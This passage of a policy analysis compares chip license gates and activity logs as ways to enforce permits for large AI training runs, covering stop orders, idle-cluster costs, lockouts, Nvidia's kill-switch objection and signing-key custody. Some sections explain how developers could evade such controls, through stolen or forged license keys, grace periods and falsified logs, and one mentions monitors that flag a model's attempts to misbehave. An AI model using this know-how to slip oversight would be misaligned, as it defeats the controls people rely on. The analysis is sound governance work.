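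A regulator could assess most of this before the run, since it concerns the developer's precautions more than the model's eventual abilities. That partly answers the objection that little is known in advance. However, the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI and feel the same pressure to compete. Under a permit rule, the safety case and the dissent could go to an outside body with its own veto.

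OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a permit for a whole run would need something similar for the first stage of training. thezvi thinks adopting the guidelines in full would be a large improvement but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks, and he would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

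A license gate could withhold the license for reinforcement learning until the regulator approved the safety case, while a log could show whether the developer started before approval. A developer that would wait for approval anyway gets the full benefit of the review under either design.

### Stopping a run that has already begun

A log can also help prevent violations if the regulator receives reports during the run and has the power to stop it. OpenAI's internal procedures suggest that the technical part is quick. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. By November 2026, OpenAI also had a control that stops further model output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家. The monitoring takes a lot of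 computing, roughly 20% of the amount used by the model activity it covers.

A regulator would be slower, because it has to notice the run, decide that it is unlawful and issue an order. With immediate reporting of hashes and the one-week matching deadline described earlier, an order might take effect on day 14. A run on 100,000 chips would then have completed 48% of its 10^26 operations, so the order would still keep the model below the threshold. A run on a million chips would have finished 11 days before the order. To stop it halfway, the regulator would have to act within a day and a half.

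The developer also has to obey an order to stop. OpenAI operates its 35-second control itself, and an outside authority may first need a court order. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. A permit law could avoid a new lawsuit each time by letting the regulator order a stop directly and requiring the cloud company that owns the chips to carry it out. A developer that owned its chips could still refuse until someone cut the power.

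With a gate, the regulator doesn't need that cooperation, because the chips stop when their licenses run out. If each large run needed a separate license, the regulator also wouldn't have to wait for existing licenses to expire. Such a gate would help most against a very large, short run by a developer willing to defy an order. It would help much less in the 93-day example, where officials would have weeks to act on the first reports.

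## Compliance costs and lockouts of legitimate users

Developers that would have obeyed the law anyway still have to pay for enforcement, and part of the expense is the same for license gates and activity logs. Activity logs also need storage and auditors' time for every large training run, and require developers to give up some secrecy. A license gate adds little further burden until it fails and blocks lawful work.

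### The price of an idle cluster

If lost computing time is valued at rental prices of $2 to $3 an hour for each chip, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million to $7.2 million a day. Recent prices are near the top of that range or above it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions at neoclouds priced Nvidia's H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53.

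| Time that 100,000 chips stand idle | At $2.74 an hour | At $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $0.27 million | $0.35 million |
| 1 day | $6.6 million | $8.5 million |
| 1 week | $46 million | $59 million |
| 6 weeks | $276 million | $356 million |

Rents can change a lot within a year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that since January, rents had risen 35% for the H100, 160% for the newer H200 and 120% for the newer B200. If the transaction index rose at the same rate as H100 rents, the same idle day would have cost about $4.9 million in January.

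A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on the example chip, which is roughly as fast as an H100. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the run costs about $190 million. One idle day for 100,000 chips adds about 3.5% to that cost. Petrie and Aarne hope their secure hardware will raise costs by only 1–2%, so one idle day could cost a developer more than the hardware does over the entire run.

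Rent is only a rough guide to the loss. An owner saves some electricity while its chips are idle, but loses more than the rent if those chips were serving paying customers or if a rival releases a model first. A lockout of a company's whole fleet would be far more expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 equaled 1.7 million H100s, which served around a billion users as well as research and training. Renting that much capacity would cost about $112 million a day.

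### What an obedient developer pays for

| Item | License gate | Activity log |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware development | 18 months to 4 years for secure hardware; months for a firmware version | Similar for logging inside the chip; possibly less for network taps |
| Replacing older chips | Necessary unless a firmware update is enough | Avoidable if taps or existing records are enough |
| Application and waiting | The same legal review | The same legal review |
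| Renewals | Every few days or weeks for every chip | None |
| Record storage | Very little | Up to tens of petabytes for a large run |
| Audits | Inspections for tampering | Inspections for tampering, and repetition of parts of the training |
| Trade secrets | The application, and how many chips are working | The application, and possibly weights, code and data |
| When the system fails | Lawful work can stop | Evidence is missing |

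Chip makers would pay for development first and presumably pass the cost on. CNAS, the source of the longer estimate in the table, suggests that instead of spending public money, the government could promise easier access to export markets to firms that build the features. That access would be worth a great deal to a company like Nvidia. A domestic permit rule offers no such reward, so the government would have to pay for the features, tie them to export policy, or make them compulsory.

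Nobody has published a full price for a gate or a log. The best available comparison is with a much simpler feature that checks a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and take perhaps six months to introduce. The system would also need 100 to 500 servers near data centers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari cites a lower estimate of under $1 million to set up and maintain a system with several dozen servers over several years. Even at the higher figure, a year of location checks costs no more than leaving a large cluster idle for two days. Industry groups still called the proposed tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress for a technical feasibility review first. They would have stronger grounds to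 object to a gate, because a chip can keep working after it fails a location check, while a gated chip can't work without a license.

Replacing older chips could be the largest compliance cost. At $2.74 an hour, a chip earns about $24,000 a year in rent, so an owner who retired 100,000 chips one year early would lose up to $2.4 billion, less the cost of running them. Old chips are also holding their value unusually well. According to Asianet Newsable, even the six-year-old A100 rents for more than it did in January 2026. A regulator could reduce the loss by letting owners keep older chips for ordinary services and requiring the new hardware only for large training runs. But people could then use the older chips to get around the rule, so inspectors would have to monitor those chips by other means.

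Storing Shavit's snapshots is cheap by comparison. During a 29-day run, 100,000 chips would save about 290,000 copies of the weights. If each copy filled the 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory, they would take up 23 petabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them for a year would cost $5.6 million, a little less than the cost of one idle day. The real figure should be lower, since weights fill only part of the memory.

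An audit that repeated 1% of the same run would require about $1.9 million of computing time, plus the cost of the auditors' salaries and the neutral cluster. A company that can spend $190 million on a run could easily cover this and the storage bill, but exposure of its methods might do it more harm. No one can estimate that loss in advance, and the developer cannot recover a secret once a rival has it. A gate reveals much less, because a license request contains little more than random numbers. A developer that cares mainly about secrecy may therefore prefer the gate.

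### How many permits and audits a year

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds. They project the total computing used for AI, assume what share goes to training, and divide that share among large and small models in the proportions of 2017–2023. Their median forecast for models above 10^26 operations implies the following numbers of new models:

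| Year | Total at the end of the year | New during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | |
| 2026 | 24 | 17 |
| 2027 | 47 | 23 |
| 2028 | 81 | 34 |

The range for the end of 2028 is wide, from 45 to 148 models. For the lower European threshold of 10^25, Kumar and Manning expect 165 models by then, up from about 30 in April 2025, or about 37 new ones a year on average. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Its median passes 200 by the start of 2030, so a regulator set up for 20 permits a year would soon be too small.

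Both forecasts count models rather than permits. They cover the whole world, so a single country would handle only some of these models. But they leave out abandoned runs and models that developers keep to themselves, which would also need permission. Epoch AI also counts a base model and the versions trained from it, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as one model, whereas a regulator might want to review the second stage separately. If every permit had four stages, as in the earlier example, 34 runs would require 136 decisions.

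If five officials spent six weeks on each application, and each official worked 45 weeks a year, the 34 applications of 2028 would occupy about 23 people full-time. For comparison, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people at the EU's AI Office work on AI safety, and they already have other duties.

Part of the work today is finding out which models exceed a threshold. Epoch AI's list, last extended in mid-2025, has 33 models that it believes exceeded 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not rule out. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates the compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, so a model estimated at 6 × 10^25 could be on either side of the American threshold. Permit applications would replace such estimates with the developer's own figures, which officials could check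 against logs.

A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning find that about 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, with little change between 2025 and 2028. Developers would have to know the size of that run, and any threshold inside the chips would need regular updates.

If chips keep activity logs, the number of inspections depends more on how many companies own large clusters than on how many models they train. Only the work of checking training transcripts grows with the number of training runs.

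No permit system exists yet, so there is no typical waiting time to use. *Recital 112*, DATUREX's copy of part of the EU AI Act's preamble, notes that large training runs take considerable planning, so much of the wait need not cost anything. A developer that applies six weeks before its chips become free loses nothing if the review takes six weeks. If it applies late, it can still use the chips for smaller experiments or for customers while it waits. The $276 million in the table is therefore close to the most that a six-week wait could cost in computing time. A lockout, unlike a wait for a permit, can stop chips already in use and prevent the owner from using them for other work.

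### How lawful chips come to be locked

The most obvious cause of lockouts is a failure of the service that signs licenses, or of the network that connects chips to it. Staggering renewals so that only some licenses expire during a short outage helps a company that serves a model to users, because the remaining chips can carry on. But a training run stops when the first few licenses expire, because its thousands of chips wait for each other's results.

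A power cut can cause a lockout even if the licensing service works perfectly, because Petrie's security blocks lose their allowance when the power goes out. A data center with 50,000 chips and 10,000 blocks on each would need 500 million new licenses when the power came back. At the earlier rate of 11,600 licenses a second, issuing them would take 12 hours. The authority would need much more capacity than ordinary renewals require.

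Defenses against cheating would lock out some legitimate users. Petrie suggests circuits that detect sudden changes in voltage, a common method of attack, and respond by resetting the allowance. If the detector were too sensitive, an ordinary electrical fault could also reset the allowance. In the FlexHEG design, as Ansari describes it, the enclosure can blow fuses in the chip if it detects an intrusion. A false alarm would disable the chip, and no new license could restore it.

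A gate that examines the workload can also misclassify lawful work as unpermitted training and stop every chip doing that job, much as a fixed budget would stop a small company's service. Petrie's gates avoid this error because they don't examine the workload.

A defense contractor or a hospital with sensitive records may forbid any connection between its network and the outside, so someone has to carry the licenses in. If the licenses use nonces, that person must first carry the chips' requests out. Daily licenses would then mean 365 round trips a year, each of which could bring in malicious software or let data leak. Numbered licenses would avoid the outward trip.

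A dispute can lock a developer out even when the licensing system works as designed. The authority might decline a renewal because it believes the developer skipped a required test, while the developer says it passed. If the dispute took 30 days to settle and the chips could do no other work in the meantime, the lost rent on 100,000 chips would be about $197 million, slightly more than the cost of the whole training run.

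Officials could also abuse the gate. A government might withhold licenses from a company that criticized it, or threaten to do so during an unrelated dispute. Ansari considers this concentration of power the main objection to remote disablement and calls the problem political rather than technical. He is concerned with leverage between states, but a domestic company would be just as exposed. One of Petrie's security goals is that nobody should be able to use the blocks to stop legitimate work. The circuits can enforce this only against outsiders, because the chips would stop if the authority itself refused to renew their licenses, whatever its motive.

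### When licenses and certificates have failed before

Most secure connections and many programs rely on certificates, signed files that authenticate a public key until a set date. If nobody renews a certificate in time, software may stop working even though nothing else has changed. Three well-known failures happened this way, without any attack.

On August 12, 2008, customers of the software company VMware could not start virtual machines on the latest version of its ESX server product. VMware had accidentally left in a time limit meant for test versions, so the software treated valid licenses as expired. Virtual machines that were already running continued to work. VMware issued a repair within about a day and, until then, advised customers to set their servers' clocks back. A regulator could hardly allow that workaround in a license gate, because people evading the permit rules would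 use it too.

Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world on March 7, 2018, when a certificate in their software expired. A fix took about a day to arrive, and owners had to download and install it by hand because the expired certificate had also disabled the normal update system.

The largest of the three failures came on December 6, 2018, when a certificate expired in Ericsson network equipment and disrupted mobile operators in Britain and Japan that had bought the same software. In Britain, about 32 million customers of O2 and the brands that use its network lost mobile data for most of a day. In Japan, SoftBank lost service on about 30 million lines for nearly four and a half hours.

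A national license gate would share that weakness, since every developer would depend on the same authority and perhaps on the same chip design. Petrie's design avoids one form of it by building the authority's public key into the circuits with no expiry date. The servers that collect requests and deliver licenses would probably still use ordinary certificates, which can expire.

These failures also suggest how much spare time a license should include. If each chip renews when half its allowance remains, a one-day license leaves at least 12 hours to repair a fault. That would have been enough for SoftBank's outage but perhaps not for the other two. A two-day license would probably have been enough for all three.

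### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

In August 2025, Nvidia made the best-known case against disabling chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published the argument after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. Nvidia was therefore trying to reassure foreign buyers as well as American lawmakers.

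Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It says a kill switch deliberately creates a single point of failure, while good security uses several layers of protection so that one flaw cannot shut down a whole system. It compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The post lists equipment that contains Nvidia chips, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and city traffic controls.

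Nvidia's post uses the Clipper chip as its historical example. The US National Security Agency introduced the chip in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users distrusted it. Nvidia concludes that governments should ask companies to remove weaknesses from their products and never to add them.

CNAS had already answered part of Nvidia's complaint in January 2024, when it argued that controls on chips don't need secret monitoring or insecure back doors. It recommended using the controls mainly on specialized data-center chips. That would leave out game consoles and most medical scanners, though hospitals that rent data-center chips could still be affected. A license gate can also be public, so that the owner knows about it, carries the messages and sees when each license expires. But a compulsory gate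 would work without the owner's consent, which is a large part of Nvidia's complaint.

The Clipper comparison is only partly fair. Clipper was meant to let officials read private messages, and a stolen key could have exposed them. A license gate needs no access to the owner's data, so the holder of the signing key could stop the chips or let them run but could not read what they compute. Clipper still shows how easily a government-backed design can contain flaws and lose users' trust.

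Nvidia has the stronger case on the single point of failure. Petrie's thousands of independent blocks make it hard for a thief to unlock a chip, but they don't protect a lawful owner from the authority's mistakes, because they all depend on the same authority.

Most of these objections don't apply to an activity log. Transformer points out that the location checks then before Congress did not require a kill switch, and neither does a log. In its post, Nvidia defends monitoring software that works with the customer's knowledge and consent. It has since gone further by requiring neoclouds abroad to use Fleet Intelligence, and its licensing software for virtual machines already slows unlicensed customers. Nvidia evidently accepts some controls in software that it runs itself, but it objects to permanent controls in the hardware, especially if someone else can operate them.

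Transformer reports a commercial concern that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei if they saw American chips as surveillance tools, although Huawei's products were well behind in quality and volume. A domestic permit rule need not apply to exported chips, but chip makers might prefer to produce one version for everyone. Foreign customers would then have to trust that nobody would activate the license gate in theirs.

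### What each remedy gives up

A chip cannot distinguish an outage of the licensing service from a deliberate refusal, because no license arrives in either case. Most remedies for an outage therefore give the same extra time to a developer that the authority wants to stop. With 100,000 of the example chips, each extra day allows 3.5 × 10^24 operations, about 3.5% of the threshold.

| Remedy | Lockouts it eases | What a refused developer gains with 100,000 chips |
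|---|---|---|
| Licenses for 7 days instead of 1 | Outages and late renewals | Up to 2.1 × 10^25 operations |
| A grace period of 3 days | Outages and expired certificates | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Slowing to 1% instead of stopping | Loss of data during any lockout | 3.5 × 10^22 per day |
| Offline delivery | Network failures and isolated sites | Nothing, unless it can store licenses |
| Three one-day emergency licenses | Service failures and urgent public needs | Up to 1.0 × 10^25 |
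| A 30-day appeal while the chips keep running | Mistaken or abusive refusals | 1.0 × 10^26, the whole threshold |

Longer licenses and grace periods are the easiest remedies to introduce and protect against the same ordinary failures, but the time they allow adds up. A developer with a week-long license, a three-day grace period and three emergency licenses could keep training for 13 days after its last renewal, long enough to perform 4.5 × 10^25 operations. With a million chips, it would exceed the threshold more than fourfold. A regulator could offer all three remedies to small owners but would have to ration them for the largest clusters, where a lockout costs the most.

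Slowing the chips to 1% of normal speed would prevent almost as much training as locking them, but a company could not serve its customers at that speed. Higher speeds would be more useful to the owner but would protect the public less. The 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in 289 days at 10% of normal speed and in only 58 days at half speed.

Offline delivery is the best compromise if each license is still issued in response to a fresh request. Petrie mentions satellite links and storage devices carried to the site. The owner loses the hours or days that transport takes, so the licenses must last at least that long. Stockpiling numbered licenses would weaken prevention far more, since 30 spare daily licenses would be enough for a full training run.

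To issue emergency licenses, the authority would need staff on call day and night, and preferably a separate service that would keep working if the main one failed. The staff would have to decide quickly on little evidence, so someone trying to evade the permit rules could falsely claim an emergency. Capping the number of emergency licenses would limit that risk. The authority could also issue them freely to hospitals and other essential services that use small clusters, since those clusters could not complete a large training run.

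Letting the chips run while an appeal is pending gives a rightly refused developer another 3.5% of the threshold each day, while stopping them costs a wrongly refused developer $6.6 million a day. A decision within three days would limit the damage to about 10^25 operations in the first case or $20 million in the second. A judge who needs longer could let the developer use the chips for other work but not for the disputed run. The state could also compensate developers for wrongful refusals. This would not weaken prevention, but an authority that fears large payments might approve permits too readily.

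Nearly all these concessions weaken enforcement less if the gate licenses individual runs. Grace periods would then help only developers whose runs the authority had previously approved, because a run that never received permission would have no license to extend. With Petrie's chip licenses, a company can get the same extra days through its lawful services and use them for secret training.

### What a failed log costs

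When an activity log fails, the chips normally keep working, and the developer loses evidence instead of computing time. Suppose the records of 100,000 chips are missing for one day of a declared run. The auditor could repeat 1% of that day's training from the developer's saved checkpoints, using about $66,000 of computing time. If this check indicated that the run had advanced by a full day's work, the chips would have had little time for anything else. Locking the same chips for a day would have cost $6.6 million.

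The exception is the version of Shavit's log in which a chip waits for a server's receipt before it resumes work. A run on 100,000 chips produces a hash about every nine seconds, so if the server failed, the next chip to log a hash would stop almost at once and soon hold up all the others. The log would then lock out its users much faster than a gate with a one-day license. Engineers can avoid this by letting the chip store the hash in protected memory and send it later.

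The legal consequences of missing records could be more expensive than the technical ones. The EU's current powers over general-purpose models indicate the possible scale. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the authorities can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of turnover, as in the earlier example, or €15 million, whichever is higher. A €15 million fine would equal the cost of leaving 100,000 chips idle for two or three days, and the earlier example's €1.5 billion fine would equal the cost of leaving them idle for more than seven months. A permit rule would have to distinguish records lost to a broken disk from records deleted deliberately, or the log could put honest developers at as much risk as the gate.

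Unlike a lockout, a failed log gives the developer little reason to hurry with repairs. A dishonest developer might even cause the failure in order to hide a training run. Regulators could limit how long records may be missing before the developer must pause or undergo an inspection. For 100,000 chips, a three-day limit would leave up to 10^25 operations unexplained, the same number that a three-day grace period allows under a license gate.

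## Managing the keys that sign licenses and logs

A chip accepts any license with a valid signature, so someone who steals the signing key can run gated chips without attacking the hardware. With activity logs, each chip signs its own records, so the regulator holds no equivalent single key, but the logs still depend on keys that the chipmaker holds.

### Who holds each secret

| Secret | Usual holder | If a thief copies it | If the holder loses it |
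|---|---|---|---|
| License signing key | The regulator or its agent | Unlimited licenses for every chip that trusts the key | Chips stop as their allowances run out |
| Firmware signing key | The chipmaker | False firmware that removes a gate or falsifies a log | No more firmware updates |
| Device key | One chip | False records for that chip | The chip can sign no new records |
| Manufacturer's root key | The chipmaker | Valid identities for chips that do not exist | No identities for new chips |

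A stolen license key helps developers who have no permit. Losing the key hurts lawful owners, and Petrie warns that destroying every copy of it would permanently disable the chips.

The chipmaker's signing key is a second master key for the firmware gate. Petrie's design stores the regulator's public key in firmware that the chipmaker signs, so anyone who stole the signing key, or bribed an employee to use it, could produce a signed version that accepts a different regulator's licenses or has no gate. The security blocks avoid this risk because their checks do not depend on firmware.

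Someone has to vouch that the device key used to sign a log belongs to a real chip. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019), a proposal for giving authorities access to locked devices, describes a common method in which the device generates its own key pair and the manufacturer signs the public key with its root key. This signature proves that the device is not a software imitation. A manufacturer can also publish a table of device public keys. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia already supports this for sites without an internet connection.

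Stealing one device key does little to hide a large run. If a developer extracted the keys of 90,000 chips in a 100,000-chip cluster and forged all their records, the other 10,000 chips would still hold true records. An auditor who picked 44 chips at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one chip with true records.

A thief with the manufacturer's root key could invent chips with clean logs and present them in place of real ones. A register of public keys made at the factory would expose the invented chips, because their keys would be missing from it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own register, so that outsiders can compare them. Registers would not help against a stolen firmware key, since firmware signed with it would run on genuine, registered chips.

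Some of Petrie's alternative security blocks share a secret with the authority instead of checking a public key. If each chip had 10,000 of these blocks, each with a 256-bit secret, the database for 50,000 chips would take up 16 gigabytes, and anyone with a copy could unlock those blocks. Combining them with ordinary blocks on the same chip could limit the damage from a theft if different people guarded the signing key and the database. A thief with only the signing key could not unlock the shared-secret blocks, which would still spoil the chip's calculations. But losing either the key or the database would then disable the chip.

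### How the internet's root key is managed

The closest working model for a license key is the root key of the internet's domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Servers that look up names can check signatures that lead back to this key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out how the operator must protect it:

1. **Generation.** Staff create the key at a planned ceremony, inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs data without revealing the key.
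2. **Backup.** They make encrypted copies for each secure site and seal them in numbered bags. Nobody may use the key until every copy has arrived. If staff lose track of a copy on the way, they must treat the key as compromised.
3. **Activation.** Three of seven outside custodians must supply credentials to switch on the HSM, and enough of them must stay while it is on.
4. **Recovery.** A separate key encrypts the backups. Seven other outsiders hold shares of it, and any five can reconstruct it. They must prove once a year that they still have their shares.
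5. **Retirement.** After a replacement takes over, the old key stays in storage for 30 days. Staff then destroy it at the next ceremony at each site.

The policy prints the PIN for every activation card, 11223344, so the protection comes from controlling the cards and the building rather than from keeping the PIN secret. An accounting firm audits the arrangements each year, and ICANN (2024), the organization responsible for the DNS root, reported a fourteenth consecutive audit without exceptions.

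A regulator could copy most of this procedure but would have to move faster. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, custodians usually meet four times a year. At a typical ceremony, the root key signs a set of working keys, which sign the root's records for the next three months. The operator needs to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which would be far too slow for chips with one-day licenses.

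A license gate could use the same two levels. The root key would stay offline, and a working key in a guarded data center would sign the billion licenses a day from the earlier example. Each chip would check the root's signature on the working key and then the working key's signature on the license.

This protects less well in chips without clocks. Internet servers can check the date and reject an expired signature. Petrie's security blocks only count operations, so they would still accept a stolen working key if a developer used it years later with the root's original signature. FlexHEG's guarantee processor could have a secure clock. A simpler chip could limit the total allowance it accepts under each working key, but it would need protected memory that survives a loss of power.

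Numbered licenses could remove the need for a working key. The authority knows the numbers in advance, so custodians could sign three months of weekly licenses at one ceremony and store them until each is due. For 100,000 chips, that is 1.3 million licenses, which would take about 22 minutes on a device that signs 1,000 per second. IANA allows something similar in an emergency, when the operator may sign records further ahead than usual and hold them until needed. A thief who took the stored licenses could run those chips for at most three months, but could not make more licenses. Licenses based on nonces cannot be signed ahead like this, because the authority does not know the nonces in advance.

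### How many custodians must sign

Suppose five custodians share control of a signing key, and a thief has a 5% chance of compromising each one in a given year, independently of the others. If any three custodians can sign, the thief must compromise at least three. The chance of this is

10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single holder. Requiring more signatures makes theft rarer, but it also makes lawful signing harder. The table assumes that each custodian also has a 5% chance of being unavailable when the authority needs a signature.

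| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that lawful signing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single holder | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Under 5-of-5, a thief would succeed about once in three million years, but nearly a quarter of signing sessions would fail, which is too many for a gate that needs licenses every day.

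On the same assumptions, IANA's three-of-seven rule for activating the HSM gives a 0.38% chance of compromise and a 0.0006% chance that too few custodians are available. Its five-of-seven rule for recovering the backups reverses the two figures. The rules therefore make routine signing easy to arrange and the backup key hard to reconstruct. A thief would also have to get into the secure sites.

The risk of theft accumulates because a thief can keep a copied secret, whereas custodians are usually unavailable only temporarily. If each custodian faces the same 5% risk of compromise every year, the chance that a thief has compromised at least three rises to 8% after five years. Custodians who hold shares of one key can reduce this to about 0.6% by jointly creating new shares every year and destroying the old ones. The public key stays the same.

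The calculation also assumes that the custodians fail independently. If all five use the same model of HSM, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in it, the yearly risk under a 3-of-5 rule rises to about 1.1%. Adding custodians would not bring the risk below 1%. Buying HSMs from different manufacturers would help more.

One way to enforce the rule is to have the chip count signatures. Petrie and Aarne give code for a chip that stores several public keys, ignores unknown and repeated signers, and accepts a message once it has enough valid signatures. With this method, no complete master key exists anywhere, but every license needs several signatures, and the security blocks would need space for the additional public keys.

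The custodians in *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* instead generate one key jointly, so that each only ever has a share. If they used their shares to produce a single signature, the chip would need no changes. IANA's method is simpler still. Its hardware security module (HSM) contains the whole key and the custodians only activate it, but anyone who defeated the HSM would have the key.

### A public key that nobody can replace

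Petrie's 2025 design fixes the public key in the circuit during manufacture. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into fuses afterwards because it reduces the risk that someone configures the chip with the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. Neither an attacker nor the regulator can replace the key later, so if someone stole the matching signing key, every chip already made would accept forged licenses for the rest of its life.

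Manufacturers could build a second public key into the chips, matching a spare signing key. If someone destroyed the first signing key, the authority could continue with the spare. The spare would hardly help against theft. The authority could send a signed order to reject the stolen key, but a developer using forged licenses would not deliver it to its chips. If the spare can sign licenses on its own, it also gives thieves a second key to steal.

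Building in five public keys and requiring signatures from three would let the system survive the theft or loss of any two signing keys without changing the chips. But separate keys can't be refreshed like shares of a single key, so thefts and losses would accumulate over the chips' lifetime. For a circuit that nobody can update, one public key with regularly refreshed shares may be safer.

Petrie also suggests using a different signing key for each batch of chips, which limits the damage from one theft, especially if the batches are small. An owner of 50,000 of the example chips could still reach the threshold in 58 days if one stolen key covered them all, but with 5,000 chips it would take about 19 months. Spreading each batch among customers would limit the damage further. If a 100,000-chip cluster contained equal numbers from 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock only 1,000 of its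 chips. Storing all the keys in the same HSM would undo this advantage.

Giving each batch of chips its own key also conflicts with hardwiring the key into the circuit. Factories print circuits through patterned masks, so a different hardwired key would require changing at least one mask. Writing the keys into fuses instead would make small batches easier, but would bring back the risk of misconfiguration that Petrie wants to avoid.

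A key stored in firmware is easier to replace, since the chipmaker can issue an update with a new one. Lawful owners would install the update, but a developer with forged licenses would keep the old version, and the 2024 firmware gate has no expiry date that would force a change. Inspectors could use attestation to check which firmware version a chip runs, but only if they knew where the chip was.

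FlexHEG could force chips to replace a stolen license key, because its firmware can expire. If the chips needed a new version every three months, a thief could use the old key for up to three months. Even a one-month limit might be too long, since 100,000 chips could reach the threshold in that time. The keys that approve firmware would also become master keys, so a regulator would have to protect them at least as carefully as the license key.

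### Replacing a key that everyone trusts

Operators of the internet's root have replaced its main key twice, in 2018, after eight years of use, and in October 2026. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that this is difficult because every server that checks signatures has to update its copy of the public key. According to ICANN, the process was disrupted twice between the replacements, first when the pandemic temporarily stopped custodians from attending ceremonies in person, and then when new HSMs required a new key.

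IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) set out a plan to publish the new key nearly two years before using it. Servers with automatic updates had to observe the key for 30 days before trusting it. ICANN found that more than 95% of the servers that reported their status had accepted it before the switch. Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* warned that a server might still miss the change, for instance if it lost its stored settings during an upgrade. Its signature checks would then fail.

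JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the October 11 switch to the new key-signing key (KSK) went as planned, though ICANN was assessing reports that it had affected some systems. The old key will remain valid until its planned revocation on January 11, 2027.

With a license gate, if 5% of a cluster's 100,000 chips similarly failed to accept a new key, those 5,000 chips would stop, and so would any training run that used the whole cluster. The authority could issue licenses under both keys for a while. This would be safe in a routine replacement, but after a theft it would also keep the thief's licenses valid.

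Fear of such failures can lead an organization to stop replacing its keys, as Microsoft did. In 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge login credentials and read the email of US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that Microsoft had stopped replacing keys of this type in 2021, after its manual replacement procedure contributed to a major outage. Microsoft could not establish how the intruders had obtained the key. A licensing authority would feel the same pressure to postpone replacement, since a mistake would stop its customers' chips at once, while an old key would appear to work perfectly.

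### Keeping a record of licenses

An attacker can misuse a key without copying it. In 2011, intruders took over the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that signed certificates for websites, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used a false Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar kept its keys in HSMs, but the devices were switched on and signed what the intruders requested. Investigators could not rule out that the intruders had issued other false certificates that were never found. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

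A hardware security module needs a reliable record of what it signs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a signing device that puts a serial number or time stamp on each firmware approval, to prevent states from secretly approving two versions. The same device could number licenses, so that a gap in the published sequence would reveal a missing license. Publishing the licenses might expose how many chips each company runs, but the authority could publish hashes and show the full licenses only to auditors.

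An inspector could compare this record with the license numbers stored on the chips. If the authority had issued 52 licenses to a chip with the firmware gate, but the chip had stored number 60 as the last one used, at least one license was forged. A thief could avoid the mismatch by forging number 52 with a huge allowance, so the firmware should reject any allowance above a set maximum.

Records cannot prove that no forged licenses exist. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is easy to prove something was signed, but proving that something was never signed probably requires evidence from every device that contains the key. If a thief had copied the key to their own computer, the evidence from that computer would be missing. In the Microsoft case, the State Department discovered the intrusion through logs of access to its mailboxes. Evidence from the chips could similarly reveal forged licenses,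 provided they were in use somewhere an inspector could reach.

### Regulator, chipmaker or several custodians

O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether national regulation or company policy would authorize a licensing scheme. The regulator decides whether to grant a training permit, but it need not hold the signing key alone. Sole custody makes responsibility clear and signing quick, but it also gives thieves a single target and lets a few officials secretly issue a license to a favored company.

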